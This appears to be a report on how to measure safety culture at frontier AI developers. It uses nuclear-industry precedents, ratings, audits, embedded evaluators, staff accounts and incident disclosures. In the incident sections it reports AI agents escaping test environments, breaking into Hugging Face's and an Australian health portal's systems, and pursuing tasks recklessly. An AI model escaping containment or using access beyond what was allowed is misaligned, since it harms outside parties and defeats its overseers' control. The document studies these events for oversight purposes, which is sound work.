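California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, requires the largest developers to give certain employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. Employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's safety rules. The company must update the employee who reported every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses.

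Both duties address failures seen at nuclear plants. ONR suspects that workers keep quiet mainly because they think reporting is futile, and a monthly update gives them some evidence that it isn't. The quarterly sharing makes it harder for a problem to be dropped as it is reported up the management chain, as the phrase "chilled work environment" was at Watts Bar.

The reporting channel covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who sees a launch rescheduled to before the safety tests has no right to use it, though a company may open it to everyone. The law also does not require a developer to publish how many reports it received or how it answered them, so directors can learn about the company's culture from the channel, but outsiders learn very little.

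SB 53 also requires these developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. This could discourage specific promises, such as a commitment to survey staff every year, because they carry a legal risk that vaguer wording avoids.

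### Scoring what companies write

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many adapted from nuclear power, aviation and finance. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or lower on the criterion for risk culture.

The chipmaker NVIDIA scored highest on this criterion, at 75%. Its framework describes building awareness of risk into engineers' daily work, holding regular safety drills and interviewing engineering teams about early warning signs. The interviews are probably the closest thing in these documents to a nuclear-style culture assessment. Anthropic and xAI each scored 50%. Anthropic earned its score for compulsory training in information security, which is only one part of safety. xAI's document says the company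 may survey employees about their "projections of important future developments in AI", but such a survey would collect forecasts and reveal little about whether staff feel able to object to a launch.

These scores describe companies' documents, not their conduct, and Stelling and colleagues warn that a company may do less or more than it has written. They do not count NVIDIA among the five developers with the most capable models. They suggest that companies outside that group may find it easier to publish ambitious commitments because they face less pressure to carry them out.

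A second rating, which covers five of the same companies, shows how much depends on which documents the raters read. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) scores whistleblowing policies out of ten, based on 29 items. The two groups agree about Anthropic, which received 90% for "speak-up culture" from SaferAI and the index's highest policy score, 5.7. They disagree about xAI, which received 75% from SaferAI but only 1.0 in the index, and about OpenAI, which received 25% and 5.4. SaferAI scored only the safety framework, and OpenAI sets out most of its protections in a separate policy. The institute also read other policies, codes of conduct and companies' answers to its questions. Someone who used these scores to measure culture could therefore rank xAI above OpenAI with SaferAI's figures and below it with the institute's.

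Comparing successive versions of one company's framework is more useful, because it can reveal softened commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places between February and August 2025, and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. One version of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils that oversaw it, but the next referred only to an "appropriate governance function". The newer version also allowed the company to consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. This creates the same problem as ONR's industry benchmark, because every company's standards can fall together without any company appearing to fall behind.

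Neither company explained these changes clearly, so outsiders cannot tell whether its practice changed too. Anthropic publicly explained at length why it removed its promise to pause development unilaterally. That let readers judge the decision, but the commitment was still weaker afterwards. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped such pledges by the summer of 2026.

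### Scoring a track record

The index also contains the most direct attempt by outsiders to rate culture at AI developers. Its indicator "Reporting Culture & Whistleblowing Track Record" covers whether employees can raise safety concerns without fear and trust that someone will address them. The evidence is meant to show behaviour rather than policy, and includes known whistleblowing cases, the use of non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements, leaders' reactions to dissent, third-party evidence on whether staff feel safe to speak up, leaks, and safety-related departures.

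The institute describes best practice as at least one anonymised survey in which 70% or more of staff agree that "I can raise safety concerns without fear". There should also be no credible case of retaliation in the past 24 months. None of the entries for the nine companies cites such a survey.

Experience at nuclear plants suggests that 70% is a low threshold. The NRC sent San Onofre a chilling effect letter even though roughly three-quarters of the workers interviewed did not report a fear of retaliation for going to the agency. Davis-Besse would probably have passed easily in 2003, a year after workers found the corrosion. The index also sets no minimum sample size. A survey of 45 people, the number of shift workers interviewed at Watts Bar, could be off by more than ten percentage points, so it could not show whether a company near the threshold had met it.

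The best-practice note also treats a lack of leaks as a good sign, on the theory that staff do not go outside the company when it deals with problems internally. Staff may equally keep quiet because they are afraid or have signed strict agreements. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, the index lists no public record of whistleblowing, retaliation or leaks. This could mean that nothing happened, that nobody dared to speak, or that no journalist was looking. Much of the evidence for the other companies concerns dismissals and lawsuits, some of them unrelated to AI safety. One case listed for Google began with a manager's sexual remarks to clients, and a tribunal dismissed the claim.

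Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai returned the institute's questionnaire. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, although xAI had answered for every earlier edition. Google DeepMind and Z.ai reported no changes to their whistleblowing policies since the previous year and skipped the questions about them, so only three companies gave new answers. Those questions cover the terms of a policy, such as who may report and which forms of retaliation it forbids, but not how many people reported or what happened next.

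All nine companies scored zero on five of the 29 items, including one on measuring how well the reporting system works. To score well on that item, a company would have to track report outcomes, investigation times, appeal rates, cases of retaliation and whether the people who reported were satisfied. Similar measures would help an analyst interpret a reporting system in aviation. The institute gave zero wherever it found no information, so some developers may collect these figures privately. Publishing them would take little effort and would be much more informative than publishing more policies.

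Seven experts reviewed evidence up to 3 June 2026 and gave each company one overall grade for governance. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba a D−, while the other four failed. The experts did not grade reporting culture separately and could decide how much weight to give it, so a company's governance grade can change when its culture has not. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture, and that it cannot verify what companies tell it. Companies control most of the evidence by choosing what to disclose. A bad grade hurts a company's reputation somewhat, and perhaps its recruiting, but has no other automatic consequences.

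### What an auditor would examine

An auditor with access to staff and internal records could check much of what the rating groups have to take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors examine the whole developer, not just one model. The audit would cover models, computing hardware and governance, which includes how the company decides to release a model and "the safety and security culture of the organization". The paper argues that evidence about governance also helps an auditor judge how far to trust the other evidence. For example, if interviews show that one team often cuts corners, the auditor has reason to recheck that team's test results.

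The proposal has four assurance levels, which differ in how much the auditor sees and how much confidence the conclusions deserve.

| Level | Typical length | Evidence relevant to culture | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Interviews with key staff about governance and reporting lines | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Release checklists, escalation logs, decision records and past incidents, plus interviews with safety, security, policy and product staff | $1 million or more |
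| 3 | Several years | Internal messages about safety, major decisions and safety exceptions as they happen, and a culture assessment across departments | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Short-notice inspections and interviews, and rewards for whistleblowers who reveal theft or hidden computing power | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for developers of advanced AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They name a safety culture assessment only at the third level, which they thought might become feasible in early 2027 if investment began soon. They do not specify a questionnaire, a sample or a pass mark for the assessment.

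Auditors at the second level may still be able to detect several forms of drift. They would interview staff about how people make decisions in practice and compare the answers with the written policy. They could also check release checklists to see whether teams had finished their tests, and escalation logs to see what happened to objections. But auditors at this level assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. TVA staff rewrote the summary of an unwelcome report about Watts Bar, and an auditor who received only the final version would have read a milder account.

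The proposal treats culture as slow to change, so auditors would assess it periodically while software monitored the models continuously. Periodic assessment may suit underlying assumptions, which can take years to change, but it suits climate less well. At the chemical company that Bergman and colleagues studied, most of the relationship between survey scores and serious incidents seemed to disappear within months.

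The board, executives and sometimes regulators would receive the full report, and auditors could publish a redacted version or a summary. The company could correct factual errors and might also fix problems before publication. Early fixes are good for safety, but if the public report left out the fixed problems, readers couldn't see how often the auditors had found the same weakness. A bad finding has no fixed consequence, since this is a proposal. Brundage and colleagues hope that insurers, investors and government buyers will demand good audits. Several contributors work for organisations that already assess AI developers, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would probably get more work if such audits became common.

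### Evaluators inside the company

One of these organisations, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, now works inside a developer. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have Anthropic equipment and space in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic cannot veto them but can require redactions.

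The earlier terms were less favorable to outside reviewers. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report when writing their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or blocked its publication, but it did neither.

Under the new arrangement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at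 least know what kind of evidence is missing.

METR's published work at Anthropic covers the models and the speed of research, but not culture. The embedded team's role could include culture, however. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that embedded evaluators would verify that a company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, and would report incidents. People who spend months in an office also see things that a questionnaire misses, such as whose objections delay a launch. Such long observation comes closest to revealing the assumptions that Schein described. But METR specialises in evaluating models, and would probably need help from people who study organisations.

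Evidence about culture should also need less redaction than evidence about research methods. For example, if a survey found that 60% of Anthropic's engineers thought deadlines came before testing, that result would not help a competitor build a better model. Trade secrecy would be a poor reason to redact it, although the developer would still have to protect respondents' identities.

METR has already published one unwelcome judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's main recourse was to publish this disagreement.

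Critics think that is too little. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the people it evaluates, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take back. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the detailed terms, and METR's later disagreement over the threshold is some evidence that it will contradict Anthropic, but the point about authority still holds. INPO's teams also depend on the industry they evaluate, but a poor INPO rating can raise a plant's insurance premium, while a critical METR report carries no comparable penalty.

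OpenAI also works with METR. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire, OpenAI described a pilot in which METR regularly assesses the risks of AI-driven research and of losing control of AI systems, but did not list culture among the subjects. METR had chosen not to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.5 model directly, partly because it lacked capacity, which supports Gyges's point about staffing.

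### The White House accord

The American government has so far relied on voluntary promises. According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

That pledge, as described, leaves open whether the auditors will look at culture. Financial auditing offers a precedent for including it, since internal control there includes the "control environment", meaning the integrity, incentives and lines of authority that make people follow the rules. Each company and its auditor would also need to decide who can redact a report and who must respond to a bad one. Since the commitments are voluntary, a company that ignored a critical audit would mainly risk embarrassment and the government's displeasure.

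A narrow audit could still provide evidence of drift, even if nobody had asked its auditors to assess culture. If a developer logged every exception to its release rules and who approved it, auditors could count the exceptions and see how many cited an earlier one.

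## What do staff accounts and incident disclosures show about AI developers?

Hardly anyone outside an AI developer can read its release logs, so most of what the public knows about culture at these companies comes from polls, departing employees, journalists' sources and the incidents the companies disclose. Only a survey with a known sample could show how common a view is. A named account can show in detail what happened to one person, and a disclosure shows what a company was willing or obliged to publish.

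### A poll of "AI workers"

In October 2026, the marketing firm Movchan Agency published a poll in which 82% of "AI workers" said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 54% said this had happened more than once. When asked why, 42% said they feared being blacklisted in the industry, and 40% said they feared losing equity, the company shares that make up much of some employees' pay.

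The question was broader than readers might assume from the headline figure. It covered "safety, capability, or accuracy" concerns, so an engineer who let an inflated accuracy figure pass in a sales meeting would count alongside one who said nothing about a dangerous model. It also asked whether people had ever stayed quiet, so someone who usually speaks up would count if they had stayed quiet once.

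Most employees in any industry would probably meet that criterion. *"Prestige Tax"*, a call for survey respondents on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a 2003 study by Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, who interviewed 40 employees outside AI and found that 85% had at least once felt unable to raise an important issue with their boss. The two studies used different questions and small or uncertain samples, but a figure of 82% would not make AI companies unusual.

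How far the 82% figure applies beyond the respondents depends on how the agency found them. People who have stayed silent may be keener to answer a poll about silence. A true share of 50% among AI workers would produce a poll result of 82% if those who had stayed silent were about 4.6 times as likely as others to take part. That would be a strong bias, but it is possible in a poll that people choose to join. Some 72% of respondents also said they would support a pause in AI capability, which may mean that worried people were more likely to answer.

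"AI workers" is also a much wider group than the staff of the few companies that train the most capable models, and a marketing agency benefits from a striking number whether or not it is right. The poll is decent evidence that some people who work on AI have kept quiet out of fear, but it isn't reliable evidence about OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Its list of reasons could help someone write a better questionnaire.

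HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* reports a survey of 2,400 executives and employees at companies that use AI. About three in ten employees felt unsafe reporting harmful behaviour by an AI system. That is far below 82%, which shows how much the wording matters, because this question covered only how people feel now about one kind of report. More usefully, 90% of the executives believed their employees were comfortable raising concerns about AI. If leaders at AI developers are equally optimistic, their assurances that their culture is open are weak evidence that it is.

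*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) surveyed experts at leading AI developers, in universities and in civil society, and 51 of the 92 people contacted replied. They rated their agreement with 50 statements about what the developers should do. A respondent could strongly agree that developers should do something while working at one that did not, so the answers show professional opinion rather than safety climate. An anonymised staff survey, which the Future of Life Institute treats as best practice, would come much closer to measuring safety climate, but the institute's entries for nine developers cite none.

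### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, explained in an October 2026 essay for The Atlantic why he had quit. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, but thought the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He wrote that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, and that the consequences of each error were growing as its models became more capable. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) adds that he cited the company's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing.

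This is a first-hand description of production pressure, and it resembles Vaughan's account of NASA, in which conscientious people keep to a schedule that nobody has to enforce. A week later, Robinson went further and called OpenAI's culture "broken" in an interview with National Public Radio (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring of models, and making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. This reply does not settle whether its launches come too fast for the checks, which was Robinson's main complaint. The company's launch dates and test records could help answer that question.

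At least one decision from the same week counts in OpenAI's favour. Constantin reports that the company shelved the launch of its Astra model after the model failed OpenAI's own safety tests. But OpenAI was under intense scrutiny at the time, and one decision is weak evidence of how it decides without such scrutiny.

Robinson wants AI developers to learn from nuclear power and adopt "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). Backup layers would stop one person's mistake from becoming a disaster, but they would also make drift harder to notice, as Rasmussen warned. A developer that took Robinson's advice would have more need to check its own habits, because its mistakes would show up less often.

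### Three dismissals and a letter

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff at the start of October 2026. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on its investigation of an incident involving Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

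The three tell it differently, and their accounts also differ from one another. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, collects them:

| Person | The reason, as that person gives it | The person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it objected to how he communicated with METR | He was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident, so talking to METR was his job |
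| Wang | OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email | The company gave her the access for recruiting, and its IT staff did not remove it when she asked |
| Balesni | He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests | He removed sensitive details before sharing material with other companies |

OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several violations, but did not disclose the details. Different reasons for different people would be consistent with that explanation, but also with the suspicion that the company went looking for reasons. Deciding between the two would require the investigation file, and it would help to know whether OpenAI had treated similar lapses by other employees the same way.

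The dismissals may have had a chilling effect no matter who is right about the reasons for them. At Watts Bar, colleagues saw a senior operator's removal from shift duty as retaliation, regardless of the reason managers gave.

In a letter published on 8 October, the three wrote that the abrupt dismissals and the company's statements about them were making current employees "afraid to speak". They were well placed to hear this from former colleagues, but their account is second-hand, they are in a dispute with the company, and they give no idea of how many employees feel that way. Interviews with a random sample of the remaining safety staff would be far better evidence, especially if the interviewer asked what each person had stopped writing down or stopped telling outside evaluators.

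OpenAI has a fair point that it cannot do this work without trusting the people who handle its secrets. Even a just culture punishes some conduct, but staff need to know which conduct, and Wang wrote that they could be next "without being told why". An employee who cannot tell what the three did wrong has good reason to avoid anything similar, which could include proper conversations with METR. The company could reduce this risk by explaining the rule to staff with invented examples, without publishing anything about the individuals.

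In the letter, the three worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR. This has not happened so far. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named METR among four outside organisations that would work inside the company.

### Staff who do speak

Other employees have criticised their companies in public and kept their jobs. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small group of senior researchers who argue openly with executives at OpenAI and elsewhere, and sometimes win. After some researchers criticised a political group that favours AI, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give it another $25 million. Employees also say they helped move the company from resisting regulation toward supporting a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. OpenAI's spokesperson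 welcomed the internal debate but attributed the company's positions to the progress of the technology.

Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and publicly attacked the company's safety practices. Several colleagues who still worked there then endorsed his concerns. This is some of the best evidence of open dissent at any developer, because employees with something to lose criticized their employer under their own names. The endorsements count in favor of Anthropic's reporting culture, but they also count against its safety practices because they suggest that these employees thought the criticism was justified.

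These critics are unusual employees, however. Curi reports that competition for the most sought-after researchers has driven some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers in such demand can annoy an executive at little risk, because rivals would quickly hire them. A junior tester or a contractor may not have that protection, and may be the person who knows that a team skipped a test. Willingness to speak also depends on the subject, as it did at Watts Bar. Someone who will argue about a bill in California may not report that their own manager signed off an unfinished review.

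More than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a petition on "pacing the frontier". Anthropic alone has more than 5,000 employees, so the signatories are probably a small part of the three workforces. The rest may have disagreed, been afraid to sign, or never seen the petition.

Seven people left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Anthropic became a public company in November 2026. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), three former employees and two other people familiar with the company said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision of putting safety at the centre and still wanted AI companies to compete on safety.

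Early employees could be right that the culture has weakened even if nobody has changed their mind. Suppose 80% of a company's first 1,000 staff would object to a rushed launch, but only half of the next 4,000 would. The share falls from 80% to 56% through hiring alone. But five sources cannot show whether this happened at Anthropic. Former employees may have left because they were unhappy, or may remember the smaller company as better than it was. Journalists also look for people with something to say, and contented staff rarely contact them.

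### What the companies disclose about their own incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. By 16 October it had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had entered real outside systems during security tests.

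The count of 19 is ambiguous in the same way as a count of aviation reports, and the dates make it harder to interpret. Most of the cases happened in May or June, so a chart by publication date would show trouble growing into the autumn, while a chart by occurrence date would show a peak in early summer. Both charts could be misleading, because OpenAI may have searched its records for those months more thoroughly after the Hugging Face incident, and later cases may not have been published yet.

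| Possible reason for more disclosure | What would point to it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| More incidents | More cases for the same amount of agent activity, including cases that outsiders find | Two competitors reported similar events within weeks of each other |
| More candour | The company publishes cases that no outsider could have discovered, and publishes them sooner | OpenAI asked METR to audit the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic judged its own models' behaviour misaligned |
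| Outside pressure | Disclosure follows a complaint, a legal deadline or press coverage | Curi's sources say executives adapted as incidents drew more scrutiny |

All three probably played a part. It would be quite a coincidence if the cultures of two rivals had improved in the same few weeks, whereas more capable agents, or public and political attention after the first disclosure, would have affected both companies at once. Hugging Face was also a victim, and a company gains less by staying silent when somebody else already has the evidence.

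What a company publishes shows its candour more clearly than how often it publishes. METR released a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident in late August, after OpenAI had invited it in. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that its models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It published this unflattering conclusion about its own product two months before selling shares. It also found no attempt at concealment by the models in the four cases, which do not include a separate incident reported by British government testers.

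The breach in Australia looks worse for OpenAI. In June one of its agents broke into a government portal for health insurance data, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By comparison, European aviation rules normally give a pilot 72 hours to report a serious event.

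Whether the delay reflects a poor reporting culture depends on when OpenAI learned of the breach. If staff knew in June, either somebody decided to wait or nobody thought it was their job to tell the Australians, and both would be bad signs. If OpenAI found the breach only in September while searching old records, its monitoring was weak, but it may have reported quickly once it knew. A developer could make such cases easier to judge by giving three dates in every disclosure: when the event happened, when an employee first noticed it, and when the company told those affected. Over a few years, the gap between the last two dates would be a better measure of reporting culture than the number of disclosures.

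Incident reports from AI developers mostly describe what the model did, but what people did beforehand is more useful for assessing safety culture. If an agent gets out of a test environment, for example, it matters whether an engineer had already warned that the environment was not properly sealed, and what happened to that warning. At the Texas City refinery, the records of earlier start-ups were better evidence of safety culture than the explosion itself. A disclosure that included earlier warnings, even in general terms, would be hard for a developer to write, and more convincing for that reason.

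### Is speaking up getting harder?

*Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a report commissioned by the US government that found significant safety concerns among workers at some of the leading companies. There seem to be more public accounts of worried staff in 2026. But the companies have also grown, reporters pay them more attention, and the incidents have given staff more to talk about, so fear could have risen, fallen or stayed the same since 2024.

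A year without public criticism would be no easier to interpret. If no OpenAI employee criticised the company publicly in 2027, it could be because the dismissals had frightened staff or because the new controls had satisfied them.

The accounts show that some employees are afraid to speak and that others speak freely, sometimes at the same company in the same week. They don't show how common this fear is, since they are consistent with a safety team in which one person in 20 is afraid and with one in which half are. The difference matters to a manager or a regulator because sorting out a few bad working relationships might be enough in the first case, while in the second, the company's leaders could no longer assume that they would hear about a dangerous model before its release.

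## Which parts of the instruments carry over to an AI developer?

An anonymous staff survey could show how common fear is at an AI developer, but researchers wrote the existing questionnaires for people who run reactors, refineries and aircraft. The statements about the work itself need rewriting, while those about how people treat one another need little change, since an engineer at OpenAI and an operator at Watts Bar can both say whether their manager listens to bad news.

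The table below illustrates how somemight adapt six of the NRC's traits into statements for a staff survey. Nobody has tested these statements at an AI developer. Staff would rate how far they agree with each one, and an assessor would compare their answers with the company's records.

| Trait | Survey statement | Record that could confirm or contradict the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership safety values and actions | A release date moves if safety tests are unfinished | Tests outstanding at each release decision, and whether the date moved |
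| Problem identification and resolution | When someone reports a fault in a test environment, we fix it before using that environment again | Dates of the report and the repair, and any tests run in between |
| Environment for raising concerns | People who object to a launch still get good projects afterwards | Later assignments, appraisals and share awards of people who objected |
| Questioning attitude | When a model passes a safety test, my colleagues check that the test itself worked | Share of passed tests that someone reran or examined in detail |
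| Work processes | Someone who understands the code reads every change to our safety monitoring before it takes effect | Review logs showing who read each change and for how long |
| Personal accountability | I could name the person responsible for each AI agent my team runs | The list of agents and their owners, compared with the agents actually running |

Most of these statements are about what colleagues and managers do, because nuclear workers agreed almost unanimously with statements about their own sense of duty. The accountability statement is about the respondent, but an assessor can check whether the answer is true.

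Suppose 85% of staff agree that releases are delayed when tests are unfinished, but three of the last four releases went ahead on schedule with unfinished tests. Most staff may never see a release decision, so the assessor should look separately at the answers of those who do. If those people also agree, they may have come to see unfinished tests as normal. If the survey answers are poor but the record shows no releases with unfinished tests, the assessor should check whether someone dropped tests from the plan so that none would be outstanding.

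At least one developer has already combined questions and records in this way. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, held 53 long interviews, and studied data on how staff used its coding tool (Anthropic, 2025). It wanted to know how AI was changing their work, but it could study safety with the same methods.

### No licensed design and no agreed count

A reactor has a licensed design and written procedures, so an inspector who finds a closed valve can look up whether it should be open. An AI developer is mostly held to a safety framework that it wrote and can rewrite. Much of its research has no procedure because nobody has run the experiments before. The NRC expects a plant to keep the number of temporary modifications low, but an AI developer's software changes every day, so nearly all of it is temporary. An assessor would therefore have to choose a few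 rules that should stay the same from one model to the next, such as who may approve a release with unfinished tests.

Outcome measures are even harder to carry over. Morrow and colleagues could compare survey scores with unplanned shutdowns, which are hard to hide and mean much the same thing at every plant. The closest equivalent at an AI developer may be the number of times a model acts outside the environment its developer confined it to. In August 2026 Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic how often its internally deployed models had done this in the past year. In a follow-up letter, he complained that the company's reply did not address the question (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

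A developer may not know how many incidents it has had. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did, and found three break-ins to outside systems. In August, staff gathering material for METR came across transcripts the search had missed and found a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The count rose because the company searched better, not because its models behaved worse. A researcher who in May had compared survey scores with known incidents would have missed the January case.

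Frequent new models also make incident counts harder to interpret. At the chemical company that Bergman and colleagues studied, a site's past incidents predicted its later ones very well, probably in part because the equipment and the work stayed much the same. An AI developer replaces its main product every few months, and the new model may cause more incidents because it can do more, even if staff are just as careful as before. To separate the effect of the model's abilities from the effect of staff care, researchers would need to compare models on similar tasks and divide incidents by the amount of work the models did.

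### Manheim's case for a safety culture, and his doubts

David Manheim, who researches risks from AI and other technologies, argued in a 2023 preprint that safety culture will be critical to many other ways of making AI safe. If people at a company do not care about safety, he wrote, most safety measures turn into box-ticking, and the company will avoid regulation or make it useless, as car makers did when they cheated on emissions tests. Audits and standards can help people who do care. But Manheim doubted that AI companies would find it easy to build a safety culture.

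One of his reasons is that a safety culture usually depends on agreement about the risks, which the AI field lacks. At a nuclear plant, everyone knows that the reactor core must not melt. Kroll and colleagues reject talk of AI as a disaster in itself, and think worrying about hypothetical future systems distracts from the harm existing ones do. By contrast, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of humans losing control. People with these opposing views could work at the same developer.

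This disagreement can make a survey average meaningless. Suppose 60 employees think of "safety" as stopping a chatbot from giving harmful advice, and rate the company's commitment to it at 6 out of 7. Another 40 think of it as keeping control of powerful models, and give a 3. The average is 4.8, but the two groups have answered different questions. A designer can avoid this by naming each danger and asking everyone about both. A large gap between the two scores would show which danger staff think the company takes more seriously.

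Manheim also pointed out that people pay more attention to risks they meet often or could suffer from themselves. A pilot is on board the aircraft, whereas most risks from AI are rare, lie in the future, or fall on people outside the company. He thought this also made routines such as checklists and drills less useful, since they mostly deal with dangers that already exist.

The incidents of 2026 have weakened part of this argument. Developers now have real break-ins to study and can adopt routines in response, such as checking before every test that a supposedly isolated machine has no internet connection. But the break-ins affected other organisations' systems, so Manheim's point about who bears the harm still holds.

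He also worried that many norms at AI companies come from academic research, where few people think about the dangers of their own work, and from start-ups that want to move fast. He thought the companies were not hiring people who cared about safety culture, and that managers cannot build one without such people. His claim about hiring was too sweeping, since Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over concerns about safety.

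Manheim said that AI companies were not putting safety ahead of profit, whereas at airlines, nuclear operators and hospitals a safety problem stops everything. This is generous to the older industries, given what managers did at Texas City and Davis-Besse. But a regulator can keep a reactor shut, which gives the reactor's managers a reason to care about safety even when it conflicts with profit.

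Equity gives employees of AI developers a stronger incentive to favor profit. A nuclear operator who delays a restart costs the employer money but usually earns the same salary, while an engineer who delays a launch may also reduce the value of their own shares. Employees who hold shares also have a reason to answer a safety culture survey favorably, even anonymously, because a poor result could lower the value of those shares if it leaked. Nobody has measured how much this affects answers. An assessor could compare the answers of staff with large and small holdings, but those with large holdings also tend to be senior or to have joined early, which might explain any difference.

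Manheim's suggestions include looking for future risks before they cause harm, having people attack a system to find its weaknesses, and carrying out audits. He expected audits to work best once a company already cares about safety, but in the near term they might at least make it widely known when a company does not.

### What can people say about work they do not see?

The nuclear survey relied on staff having seen how their colleagues work. At an AI developer, many of those colleagues are now AI agents. Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese financial outlet's report on the company's stock market filing. Over that quarter, daily code contributions per engineer were more than 45 times the 2024 level.

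Anthropic estimates that Claude also led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from almost none in February. Huamani (2026) explains in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* that "leading" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at the company that month, or roughly six for every employee.

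An engineer who supervises several agents may see little more than the summaries the agents write. One employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* had not written any code for about five months. Another wrote that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." A survey could usefully show how many engineers feel the same way, but it could not show what the agents had done.

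The change may also give people fewer ways to learn about one another's work. An Anthropic employee said colleagues used to ask each other for small favours, such as help running a script, and called each request that now goes to Claude "a lost bid for human collaboration". Someone who helps a colleague with a script may notice that the colleague has switched off a safety check. If fewer people see each other's work, they will have less evidence for their answers about what colleagues do.

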